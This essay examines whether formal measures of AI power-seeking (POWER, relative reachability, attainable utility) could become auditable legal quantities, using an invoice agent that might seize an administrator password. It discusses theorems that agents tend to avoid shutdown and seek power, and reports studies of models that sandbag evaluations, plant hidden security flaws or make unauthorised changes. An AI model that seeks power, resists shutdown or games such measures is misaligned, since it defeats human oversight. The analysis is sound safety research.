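# Can Formal Measures of AI Power Become Auditable Legal Quantities?

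## What a law against power-seeking would need to measure

In AI research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means to bring about many different results. These means include money, computing capacity, access to accounts and freedom from being switched off. They are useful for almost any goal, so researchers worry that even a system with a harmless task might have a reason to acquire them. Some researchers have defined power mathematically for an *agent*, meaning any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Their definitions measure how well the agent could do on average across many goals, which situations it can bring about, or how much information its actions can carry into the future.

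These definitions would not necessarily be usable in legislation. A *legal quantity* is a number to which a rule attaches consequences. For example, a law might cap the number, or set a threshold above which a company must file a report or rebut a presumption. A quantity is *auditable* if an independent party can recompute it from available records, with a known error. Scientists and lawmakers have already begun to write rules about the power of AI systems, but they do not yet have a measure of it.

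### Power in the existing texts

At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, scientists from several countries proposed five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern self-replication and self-improvement, weapons, cyberattacks, deception and power. On power, the signatories wrote that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

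A regulator applying that sentence would need to know what counts as power, what to compare an increase with, and how large an increase is undue. The words "take actions to" also suggest a purpose, so the regulator might have to distinguish a system that set out to gain power from one that gained it as a side effect. Some of the other red lines are easier to apply. The one on cyberattacks refers to serious financial losses, which can at least be measured in money, and the one on weapons refers in part to existing conventions.

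It would be unfair to read a short statement by scientists as if it were a statute. The signatories knew that work remained, and asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before systems came close to crossing them. They also put the burden on developers to prove that their systems stay within the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". But developers can't give a quantitative guarantee about power until someone chooses which quantity to measure.

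The American proposal is a bill with criminal penalties, under which individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which for the sponsors includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a version in which the second definition covers "destruction or disempowerment".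 Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

Disempowerment means that people lose power, so a literal test for it would have to measure both the power humanity has now and the power it would have left after the system carried out its plan. The test would require both measurements even for a system that has done nothing yet, because the definition depends on what a system can do. The sponsors' summary gives no unit for either one.

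The bill would also ban systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion would cover any program that can bluff at poker.

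Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, objected that the list already covers AI systems in use. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in the research. Schlangen conceded that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but said the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors' press release had described current models as able to automate research. It also described them as able to get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is another trait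 on the list.

As a reading of the wording, this objection seems right. It is less damaging to the sponsors' wider aim, since they do want to halt the most advanced development for a time. Still, a pause that lasts until a new federal department has written its rules is different from an outright ban, and Casar told reporters that the pause would not reach all AI systems. A developer who wanted to know whether a particular model was legal would have nothing to calculate. Schlangen added that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so an honest mistake about a vague term could be dangerous too. (Vagueness is a legal defect in its own right.)

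The European Commission used the term in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which it released to help developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

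The Code lists "power-seeking" among *model propensities*, which are tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways. The term appears in quotation marks in the eighth entry, alongside "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to goal modification. The Code also lists it as a possible cause of loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. But the glossary doesn't define it, so each signatory has to decide what power-seeking would look like in its own model. The Code is more precise about security, where it defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

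The three texts also cover different things. The Beijing red line concerns actions, the American definition concerns capabilities, and the entry in the European list concerns a tendency. A system may be able to gain power but have no tendency to do so, or have the tendency but never get the chance to act on it. So a formula that suits one of these rules could be useless for another.

A related problem arose when 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London in December 2025 to try to turn red lines into enforceable thresholds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organisers' account of the session, includes the complaint that any limit on self-improvement looks arbitrary because AI improves itself continuously. In the discussion of psychological manipulation, several participants argued that if regulators wait for "quantifiable evidence"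 before they act, they may never address the harm.

Courts decide fraud and negligence cases without a formula, and a legislature could forbid an AI system to use a stolen password without measuring anybody's power. A number becomes necessary when the rule depends on degree, as a cap or a reporting threshold does. A number also appeals to a company that wants to know in advance what the law allows. But an equation alone doesn't make a number suitable for these uses.

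### Five tests for a legal number

The tests below are demanding, though ordinary regulation meets them often enough.

1. *Fixed or observable inputs.* Everything that goes into the calculation is either written into the rule or readable from records.
2. *Agreement between auditors.* Two competent people who work separately from the same records arrive at the same number, within a stated tolerance.
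3. *Known error.* The auditor can say how far the result is likely to be from the true value.
4. *Predictability for the regulated party.* A company can work out, before it acts, roughly what the number will be.
5. *Resistance to gaming.* Nobody can lower the number cheaply while leaving the danger as it was.

The alcohol limit for drivers in England and Wales, 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, is a good example. Parliament set the limit, and a laboratory measures the alcohol in a driver's blood specimen. The driver can have part of the specimen analysed by another expert. The laboratory repeats the measurement and subtracts an allowance for error before comparing the result with the limit, so any doubt favours the driver. Drivers can predict whether they are over the alcohol limit a little less easily than whether they are speeding, because they have no equivalent of a speedometer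 for blood alcohol. But those who drink nothing know they are under the limit, and cheap breath testers give everyone else a rough idea.

Making the alcohol reading hard to game took more work. A driver might refuse the test, so Parliament made refusal an offence. A driver might also claim to have drunk the alcohol after the journey, which lawyers call the hip-flask defence, and the law requires the driver to prove it. The reading is hard to game partly because of its chemistry and partly because of these rules.

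The blood-alcohol level is also a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to observe. The law is concerned with impaired driving, but the same level impairs some people more than others. Parliament accepted this mismatch and made it an offence to drive above the limit, whether or not the driver was impaired. A legal measure of AI power could also be imperfect, as long as a breach of the limit usually indicated danger.

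Parts of the five tests already appear in the European Code, as standards for the experiments that developers run on their models. The Code's glossary defines *reproducibility* as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This is a weaker requirement than agreement between auditors, because two laboratories that run the same program on the same data should get the same output even if the program rests on a bad assumption. Agreement is harder to reach when two auditors must each choose the assumptions, as they usually must when measuring power.

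The Code's *external validity* is closer to what a court would care about, because it concerns whether results from a test environment can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside it. The Code also covers a specific obstacle to this, since its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Unlike a driver's blood in an alcohol test, an AI agent may itself try to game the measurement, as may the company.

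### The invoice agent

A small example helps explain the formal measures. A company uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. At the start, the agent either takes an administrator password or does not, and the choice is final. Without the password, it works from a limited account and can end in outcome A or B. With the password, it works from the administrator account and can end in A, B, C or D. If somebody switches the agent off, only one outcome is left, and every outcome is permanent.

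Suppose, for example, that in A the agent pays the invoices on their due dates, and in B it pays them early for a discount. In C it removes the requirement that the clerk approve future payments, and in D it locks the finance staff out of the system.

| Position of the agent | Outcomes still open to it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, before the choice | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Limited account | A, B | 2 |
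| Administrator account | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Switched off | One fixed outcome | 1 |

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, as detailed as the analysis requires. The example has eight states: the start, the two accounts, the four lettered outcomes and being switched off. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as taking the password. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, for example "leave the password, then go to A".

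The *environment model* describes the states the world can be in and how the agent's actions change them, with probabilities where the result is uncertain. A few sentences are enough to describe the invoice agent's environment, but for a real agent with a web browser and an email account, somebody would have to decide which of countless possible states to include.

A *reward function* scores each state by how well it serves a goal. An owner who only wants bills paid on time might score A at 1 and every other state at 0. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), for each step of delay. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards.

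The agent starts at step 0, is in one of its accounts at step 1, and can be in A from step 2 onwards, where it collects a reward of 1 at every step. The value is γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + ⋯ = γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.5 when γ is 0.5. The agent and the company are the same in both calculations, and the analyst has changed only how much weight future rewards get.

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest value for a given reward function. If the goal is A, the agent does equally well with or without the password, because it can reach A from either account, but if the goal is C, it needs the password. The benefit of extra access therefore depends on the agent's goal, and an auditor may not know that goal.

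A *bit* is the amount of information needed to determine which of two equally likely possibilities is true. It takes two bits to decide among four equally likely possibilities, and zero bits if there is only one possibility.

The Beijing red line is hard to apply to this agent, even with everything laid out in a table. Suppose that power is the number of outcomes still open. Taking the password does not increase the agent's power compared with its position at the start, since four outcomes were open before and four are open afterwards. But the agent has twice as much power as it would have had if it had left the password alone. Both comparisons are reasonable, so a rule would have to specify one of them. The count also does not help to decide whether the agent increased its power "unduly". If the company's IT manager had given the agent the password for a legitimate job, every number in the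 table would be the same, and only a record of the permission would show the difference.

Another weakness of the count is that it depends on how the analyst describes the world. One auditor might list "locks the finance staff out" as a single outcome and find four outcomes open to the administrator account. Another might distinguish locking out the payments team from locking out the whole department and find five, without either miscounting. The count also gives every outcome the same weight, regardless of how much it matters to any goal an agent might have.

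## Power as average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) measures power by averaging over goals instead of counting open outcomes. It starts from a common philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with many plans, and a prisoner has little power because most plans require leaving the cell. The paper's measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent in a given position would do on average if it received a random goal and pursued it perfectly.

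### Building the formula

The calculation begins with the *optimal value* of a state for a single goal, which is the discounted total reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. It is written V*(s, γ), where s is the state and γ is the discount rate. For the owner who rewards only outcome A, both accounts have an optimal value of 9 when γ is 0.9. If the goal is C instead, the administrator account still has a value of 9, but the limited account has a value of 0.

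An auditor who doesn't know the goal can average the optimal value over several possible goals. If the two goals are equally likely, the average is 4.5 for the limited account and 9 for the administrator account.

Turner and colleagues found two faults in this average. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence, so they subtract that reward. The average also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights on all the time steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Without the current step, the weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels this out and leaves an average reward per future step:

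POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state, and E is the average over the reward distribution. In the example with two goals, the formula turns 4.5 and 9 into 0.5 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

### The invoice agent's scores

Two goals are too few to represent goals in general. One neutral choice, which Turner and colleagues use in their examples, is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

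A switched-off agent stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the limited account, an optimal agent goes to A or B, whichever has the higher reward, and stays there. Its POWER is therefore the average of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, k random points divide a line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point averages k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two points.

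| Position of the agent | Outcomes still open to it | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 1/2 |
| Limited account | 2 | 2/3 |
| Administrator account | 4 | 4/5 |

These scores are the same for any γ, since the agent reaches its favourite outcome in one step. The start's POWER depends on γ because the agent spends a step in one of the accounts on the way and collects that account's reward. It is about 0.78 when γ is 0.9, and approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

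An agent that can do nothing still scores 1/2 on this scale, because a random goal is moderately well satisfied on average even if nobody acts on it. Scores also bunch together near 1 as the number of reachable outcomes grows. Going from two outcomes to four adds 0.13, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005, so a legal cap set near 1 would barely distinguish between agents with very different numbers of reachable outcomes.

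POWER is still more than a rescaled count. In one example by Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and another state, where it can't stay. As γ approaches 1, the agent's POWER approaches 7/12, because it can receive the other state's reward only every second step. For an agent that can stay in either state, the limit is 2/3.

Once somebody has fixed the environment model, the reward distribution and γ, the rest is arithmetic. Turner and colleagues published code that does it for small environments without chance events. Two auditors with the same inputs would agree exactly, but they might not choose the same inputs. (A distribution that rewards only being switched off gives the switched-off agent the maximum score.)

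### Power-seeking actions

Under Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. Taking the password leads to a state with a POWER of 4/5 and leaving it leads to one with 2/3, so taking it is the power-seeking choice. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so a regulator using it would not need the inquiry into purpose that the Beijing red line seems to require.

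A workable rule against power-seeking needs a permitted margin as well as a baseline. Suppose the agent could also switch itself off at the start. Leaving the password alone would then be power-seeking compared with switching off, because it scores 2/3 and switching off scores 1/2. A literal ban on power-seeking actions would leave the agent with only the lowest-scoring option. Even with a margin, the choice of baseline can decide the case, as it can with the simple count. With γ at 0.9, an agent that takes the password has 0.13 more POWER than if it had left the password alone, but only 0.02 more than it had at the start. If the law allowed increases of up to 0.1, taking the password would be illegal by the first baseline and legal by the second.

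Reversible actions are a further difficulty. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The choice in the invoice example is final, but if the agent could pick up the password and hand it back at any time, and γ were 0.99, holding the password would change its POWER by at most 0.01. This makes sense, since an agent that can take a password at any time already has most of the power that comes with it. But it would be awkward for a rule about acquiring power, because the large increase in POWER happens when somebody leaves the password within reach, and POWER barely changes when the agent takes it.

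### The permutation theorem

Because POWER depends on the reward distribution, Turner and colleagues looked for a result that would hold for any distribution. They used *permutations*, which reassign the same rewards to different states.

If the available rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and being switched off. In two of the six, being switched off gets the 10, so a switched-off agent has more POWER than one in the limited account. In the other four, A or B gets the 10, so the agent in the limited account has more. Each of the first two assignments can be turned into two of the other four by swapping the reward for being switched off with A's or with B's.

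The general theorem applies when one state's options contain a copy of another's, meaning that swapping the labels on some states can match everything the agent could do from the poorer state to something it could do from the richer one. Then, for any reward distribution, at least as many reassignments give the richer state more POWER as give it less. A companion theorem shows that, under further conditions that the password example meets, the action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often across the reassignments as the action that keeps fewer. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most reassignments favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

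Turner and colleagues use "most" as in a vote where each reassignment counts once, and they acknowledge that some reassignments may be likelier than others in practice. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, for example. So four cases out of six does not mean a 67% chance that the invoice agent would resist being switched off. If its goal really is to pay bills on time, the reassignments describe goals that other agents might have had. The theorem describes tendencies across goals, so an auditor can't use it to measure a single agent.

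A higher POWER score also does not always mean that an action is more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which one route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3. The higher-scoring route is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

All of this assumes the agent finds the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Passwords raise the same problem. Suppose the invoice agent's limited account had a login box. Some policy types the administrator password at the first attempt, so an optimal agent would do the same. With γ close to 1, the limited account would then score almost 4/5, and keeping the password secret would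 hardly change the measurement.

Turner and colleagues suggest a variant, suboptimal POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows for each goal. Their example is an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action from an astronomical number of actions. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned to reach three of the states, it scores 3/4, and an agent that can find all five scores 5/6.

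This measure is closer to what a regulator would want, since a clumsy agent and a skilled one with the same access would get different scores. But the auditor has to know how the agent would behave under every goal in the distribution, including goals nobody has given it. Testing a sample of goals might work for an agent that does its best, but it would fail for one that deliberately underperforms, a possibility the European Code already recognises.

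*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that power-seeking tendencies don't depend on optimality. Its results cover any procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if permuting the settings can turn every choice of the smaller set into a choice of the larger. A procedure that always picks the same outcome, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. If n different permutations can each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

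Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts with five possible actions. For an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward settings favour the other four actions as favour moving down. Longer-term results depend on the agent's skill. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore is more capable and probably can be retargeted to those rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and therefore produce more power-seeking.

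The new theorem removes an unrealistic assumption, but an auditor still faces the earlier limitation, because the theorem gives a ratio across many possible settings and a company releases an agent with only one.

Turner's view of the framework has changed. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent is trying to do. Rewards adjust a neural network during training, and the trained network need not pursue reward in new situations. Turner later called it a serious error to have dismissed a critic who thought the study of optimal policies was misguided, but still thought the theorems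 were informative about goals that an agent represents internally.

That reservation matters for measurement because the training reward is the evidence about an agent's goals that a company could most easily give an auditor. If the reward is a poor guide to those goals, the auditor can't use it to build a realistic reward distribution.

### Whether the theorems predict real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems reveal little about agents that somebody might actually build, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Thorstad imagines somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, this person would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most permutations of the values favour a crime, but the person is hardly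 more likely to commit one.

A defender of the theorems could reply that it is fair to start from ignorance, because nobody knows an AI system's values as well as people know their own. That may be a good reason for caution when designing such systems, but it doesn't help a court decide whether a particular agent exceeded a limit.

Thorstad also turns the theorem around by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for instance, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reassignments favour going there. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that any sensible agent would treat all that sheep-counting as one outcome, but this reply drops the appeal to the number of states, on which the original argument about shutdown relied.

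A company could use the same trick on a regulator. Suppose it describes the switched-off invoice agent as having nine standby modes that the agent can move between or stay in. The agent's POWER when switched off then rises from 1/2 to 9/10, which is more than it would have with the administrator password.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the idea that agents tend to seek power. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about an agent's goals and finds that some rankings of positions still predict its choices. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. The administrator account is an example. Suppose that the agent cares only about the final outcome and that its preferences are uniformly random, as before. Half of such agents like C or D best and take the password.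 The other half like A or B best and have no reason to prefer either account. If they choose by coin toss, three-quarters of all the agents take the password.

Tarsney proves, however, that no complete ranking of positions can work like this for every neutral distribution of goals. The following example adapts the proof to four outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should take the veto, which guarantees it a satisfactory outcome, whereas the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

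POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only because the analyst has picked a reward distribution. With independent uniform rewards, the veto and the boost both score exactly 0.6. The four rewards add up to 2 on average, the lowest averages 1/5 and the highest 4/5, so the veto gives (2 − 1/5)/3 and the boost gives (2 + 2 × 4/5)/6. An auditor would report a tie, although each of the two agents just described clearly prefers one position.

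According to Tarsney, predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. This is the case the American bill's sponsors had in mind when they referred to the disempowerment of humanity. But one agent can gain power without anybody else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings for everyone, so each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power tends to come at another's expense, but Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. A regulator applying the American definition would therefore have to calculate a separate score for the people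 affected, before and after the agent acts.

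## Reachability and attainable-utility measures

Some researchers measure change directly, using *impact measures* that score how far an action alters what an agent can still bring about. They compare this with a *baseline*, usually the situation that would have existed without the action. The idea comes from work on side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, but they can subtract a penalty from its reward when it changes what is possible afterwards.

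Law often makes a similar comparison. If a clerk who may sign cheques up to £5,000 signs one for £20,000, a court compares the cheque with the authorisation and doesn't have to work out how powerful the clerk is. An impact measure might allow the same kind of judgment about an AI agent, provided the baseline represents what the agent was allowed to do.

### Options lost

The simplest measure of an agent's options counts the outcomes open to it, scoring each one 1 if it is open and 0 if it is not. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also accounts for distance. It defines the reachability of a state x from a state s, written R(s; x), as γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If γ is 1, distance makes no difference,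 and in a world without chance events the result is again 1 or 0.

*Relative reachability* compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

RR(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. For each one, the formula subtracts the reachability the agent has now from what it would have had in the baseline and replaces any negative result with 0, so only losses count. Averaging over many states also makes the penalty depend on the size of the damage. Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so an agent that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

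Doing nothing at the start of the invoice example means leaving the password alone, so the baseline is the limited account. With γ at 1, the reachabilities of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0 from the limited account and 1, 1, 1 and 1 from the administrator account. The agent has lost no outcome by taking the password, and its score is 0, the same as if it had done nothing. (If the average covered all eight states, the score would be 1/8, because an agent with the password can no longer be in the limited account. That is hardly the reason anyone would object.)

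### Options gained or lost

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with *auxiliary goals*, which are reward functions that the agent isn't pursuing but could pursue. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is how well it could do if it pursued that goal from now on. Averaged over n auxiliary goals, the penalty for taking action a in state s is:

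Penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i if the agent takes action a first, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) multiplies the penalty by λ, which sets how cautious the agent should be, and subtracts the result from the agent's ordinary reward.

The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. An agent that has been switched off can achieve almost nothing, so evading an imminent shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because a measure that ignored them would not penalize this evasion.

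Suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each outcome, worth 1 if the agent can reach that outcome and 0 if not. Taking the password changes nothing for A and B but adds 1 each for C and D, so the average change is 0.5. The average would be 0 if the auxiliary goals covered only A and B, the agent's legitimate business, and 1 if they covered only C and D. The result therefore depends on who chooses the auxiliary goals. It also depends on the scaling, since the 2019 paper divides the total change by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, which would turn the 0.5 into 1.

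AUP can also detect a change that POWER does not. If an agent swapped access to B for access to C, it would still have two outcomes open and, with independent uniform rewards, the same POWER. AUP measures the change for each goal separately, so it would give 0.5.

But it doesn't distinguish an agent that gains two outcomes from one that loses two. If the invoice agent switched itself off, it would lose A and B, again an average change of 0.5. A rule against power-seeking would probably have to count gains and ignore losses, the opposite of relative reachability. That version would give 0.5 for taking the password and 0 for switching off. Neither paper tested it, since both were mainly about preventing damage.

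### Three baselines

The *starting state*, the situation when the agent was first switched on, is the obvious baseline, but it works badly in a world that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a *gridworld*, a small simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to reach a goal square while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten the sushi, an irreversible change.

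The *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything, solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

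*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for a change once and has no reason to undo it. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. Both measures did well in the sushi and vase worlds with this baseline. Delayed effects complicate the comparison, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact. Both groups therefore also compare what would happen later if the agent stopped acting.

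As with the simple count and POWER, the baseline changes the invoice agent's scores.

| Position of the agent | Baseline | Relative reachability, A to D | Attainable utility, goals A to D | Attainable utility, goals A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | Limited account | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Switched off | Limited account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Administrator account | Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
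| Limited account | Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the starting state is the baseline, the first two measures penalise only the agent that leaves the password alone, because that agent gives up C and D.

Stepwise inaction avoids this, but its baseline updates after each action. Once the agent has the password, the next comparison starts from the administrator account. If the law limited only the score of each action, an agent could collect many small permissions without ever exceeding the limit, so the law would also need to limit the running total.

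### From gridworlds to office software

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The tasks involved a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a belt and a pallet moving towards a person. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and to its ignoring gains in reachability, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch came too late for the penalty to capture it.

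These worlds had only dozens of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that relative reachability in its exact form, which considers every pair of states, is impractical in anything more complex. SafeLife, a harder test, is a set of game levels with billions of possible states, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, and an agent can destroy a fragile pattern just by walking past. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the levels, described both measures as needing further research before they could be used in large, changing environments.

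Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from images of random exploration. The side-effect score measured how much the fragile green patterns at the end of an episode differed from those that would have existed without the agent. They trained the comparison agent with the same algorithm but no penalty.

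| Task | Side effects, as a share of the comparison agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are good for a method that received no information about which side effects mattered, but they are less reassuring as a basis for measurement. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. The agent also stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough.

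Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) clarified the purpose of such penalties in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which studies an assistant that learns its true goal only later. Its best policy balances expected reward against its own POWER, because it must stay able to pursue whatever goal it receives. They warned that such an assistant might prevent people from correcting it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. As with POWER, a regulator would need a separate score for the people affected.

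Much of the recent work on language-model agents seldom calculates reachable futures. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers now consider side effects mostly when evaluating agents. *POLAR* (2026) looks up each of an agent's actions in an annotated catalogue to score whether it can be undone. An action with an effect outside the system, for example, scores 0. The calculation gives the same result on every run, but someone still has to write the annotations.

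*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest successor to AUP. It keeps the comparison with a cautious baseline action but replaces attainable utilities with any scores an overseer can supply. In one test, a coding agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, with a 50% chance that it was secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model. Without the penalty, the system chose a sabotaged solution in 55% of cases. With the penalty adjusted to a target of 5%, it did so in 5.0% of cases, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%. After each choice, the system was told whether the solution had been sabotaged and adjusted its caution accordingly. A regulator would rarely have that information so quickly.

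Other researchers specify the forbidden effects in advance. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless tasks, each with a fixed test for one harmful side effect. In one task, an agent had to avoid merging the same text twice, and it did so by emptying the user's source file. On average, the best current agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. Chen and colleagues had selected tasks on which weaker agents caused the harm, so the 37% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

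*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the most useful experiment for legal purposes. It covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts the agent's changes from its log and reports any that are neither on the list nor incidental to it. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, and 7.6% included one visible to outsiders.

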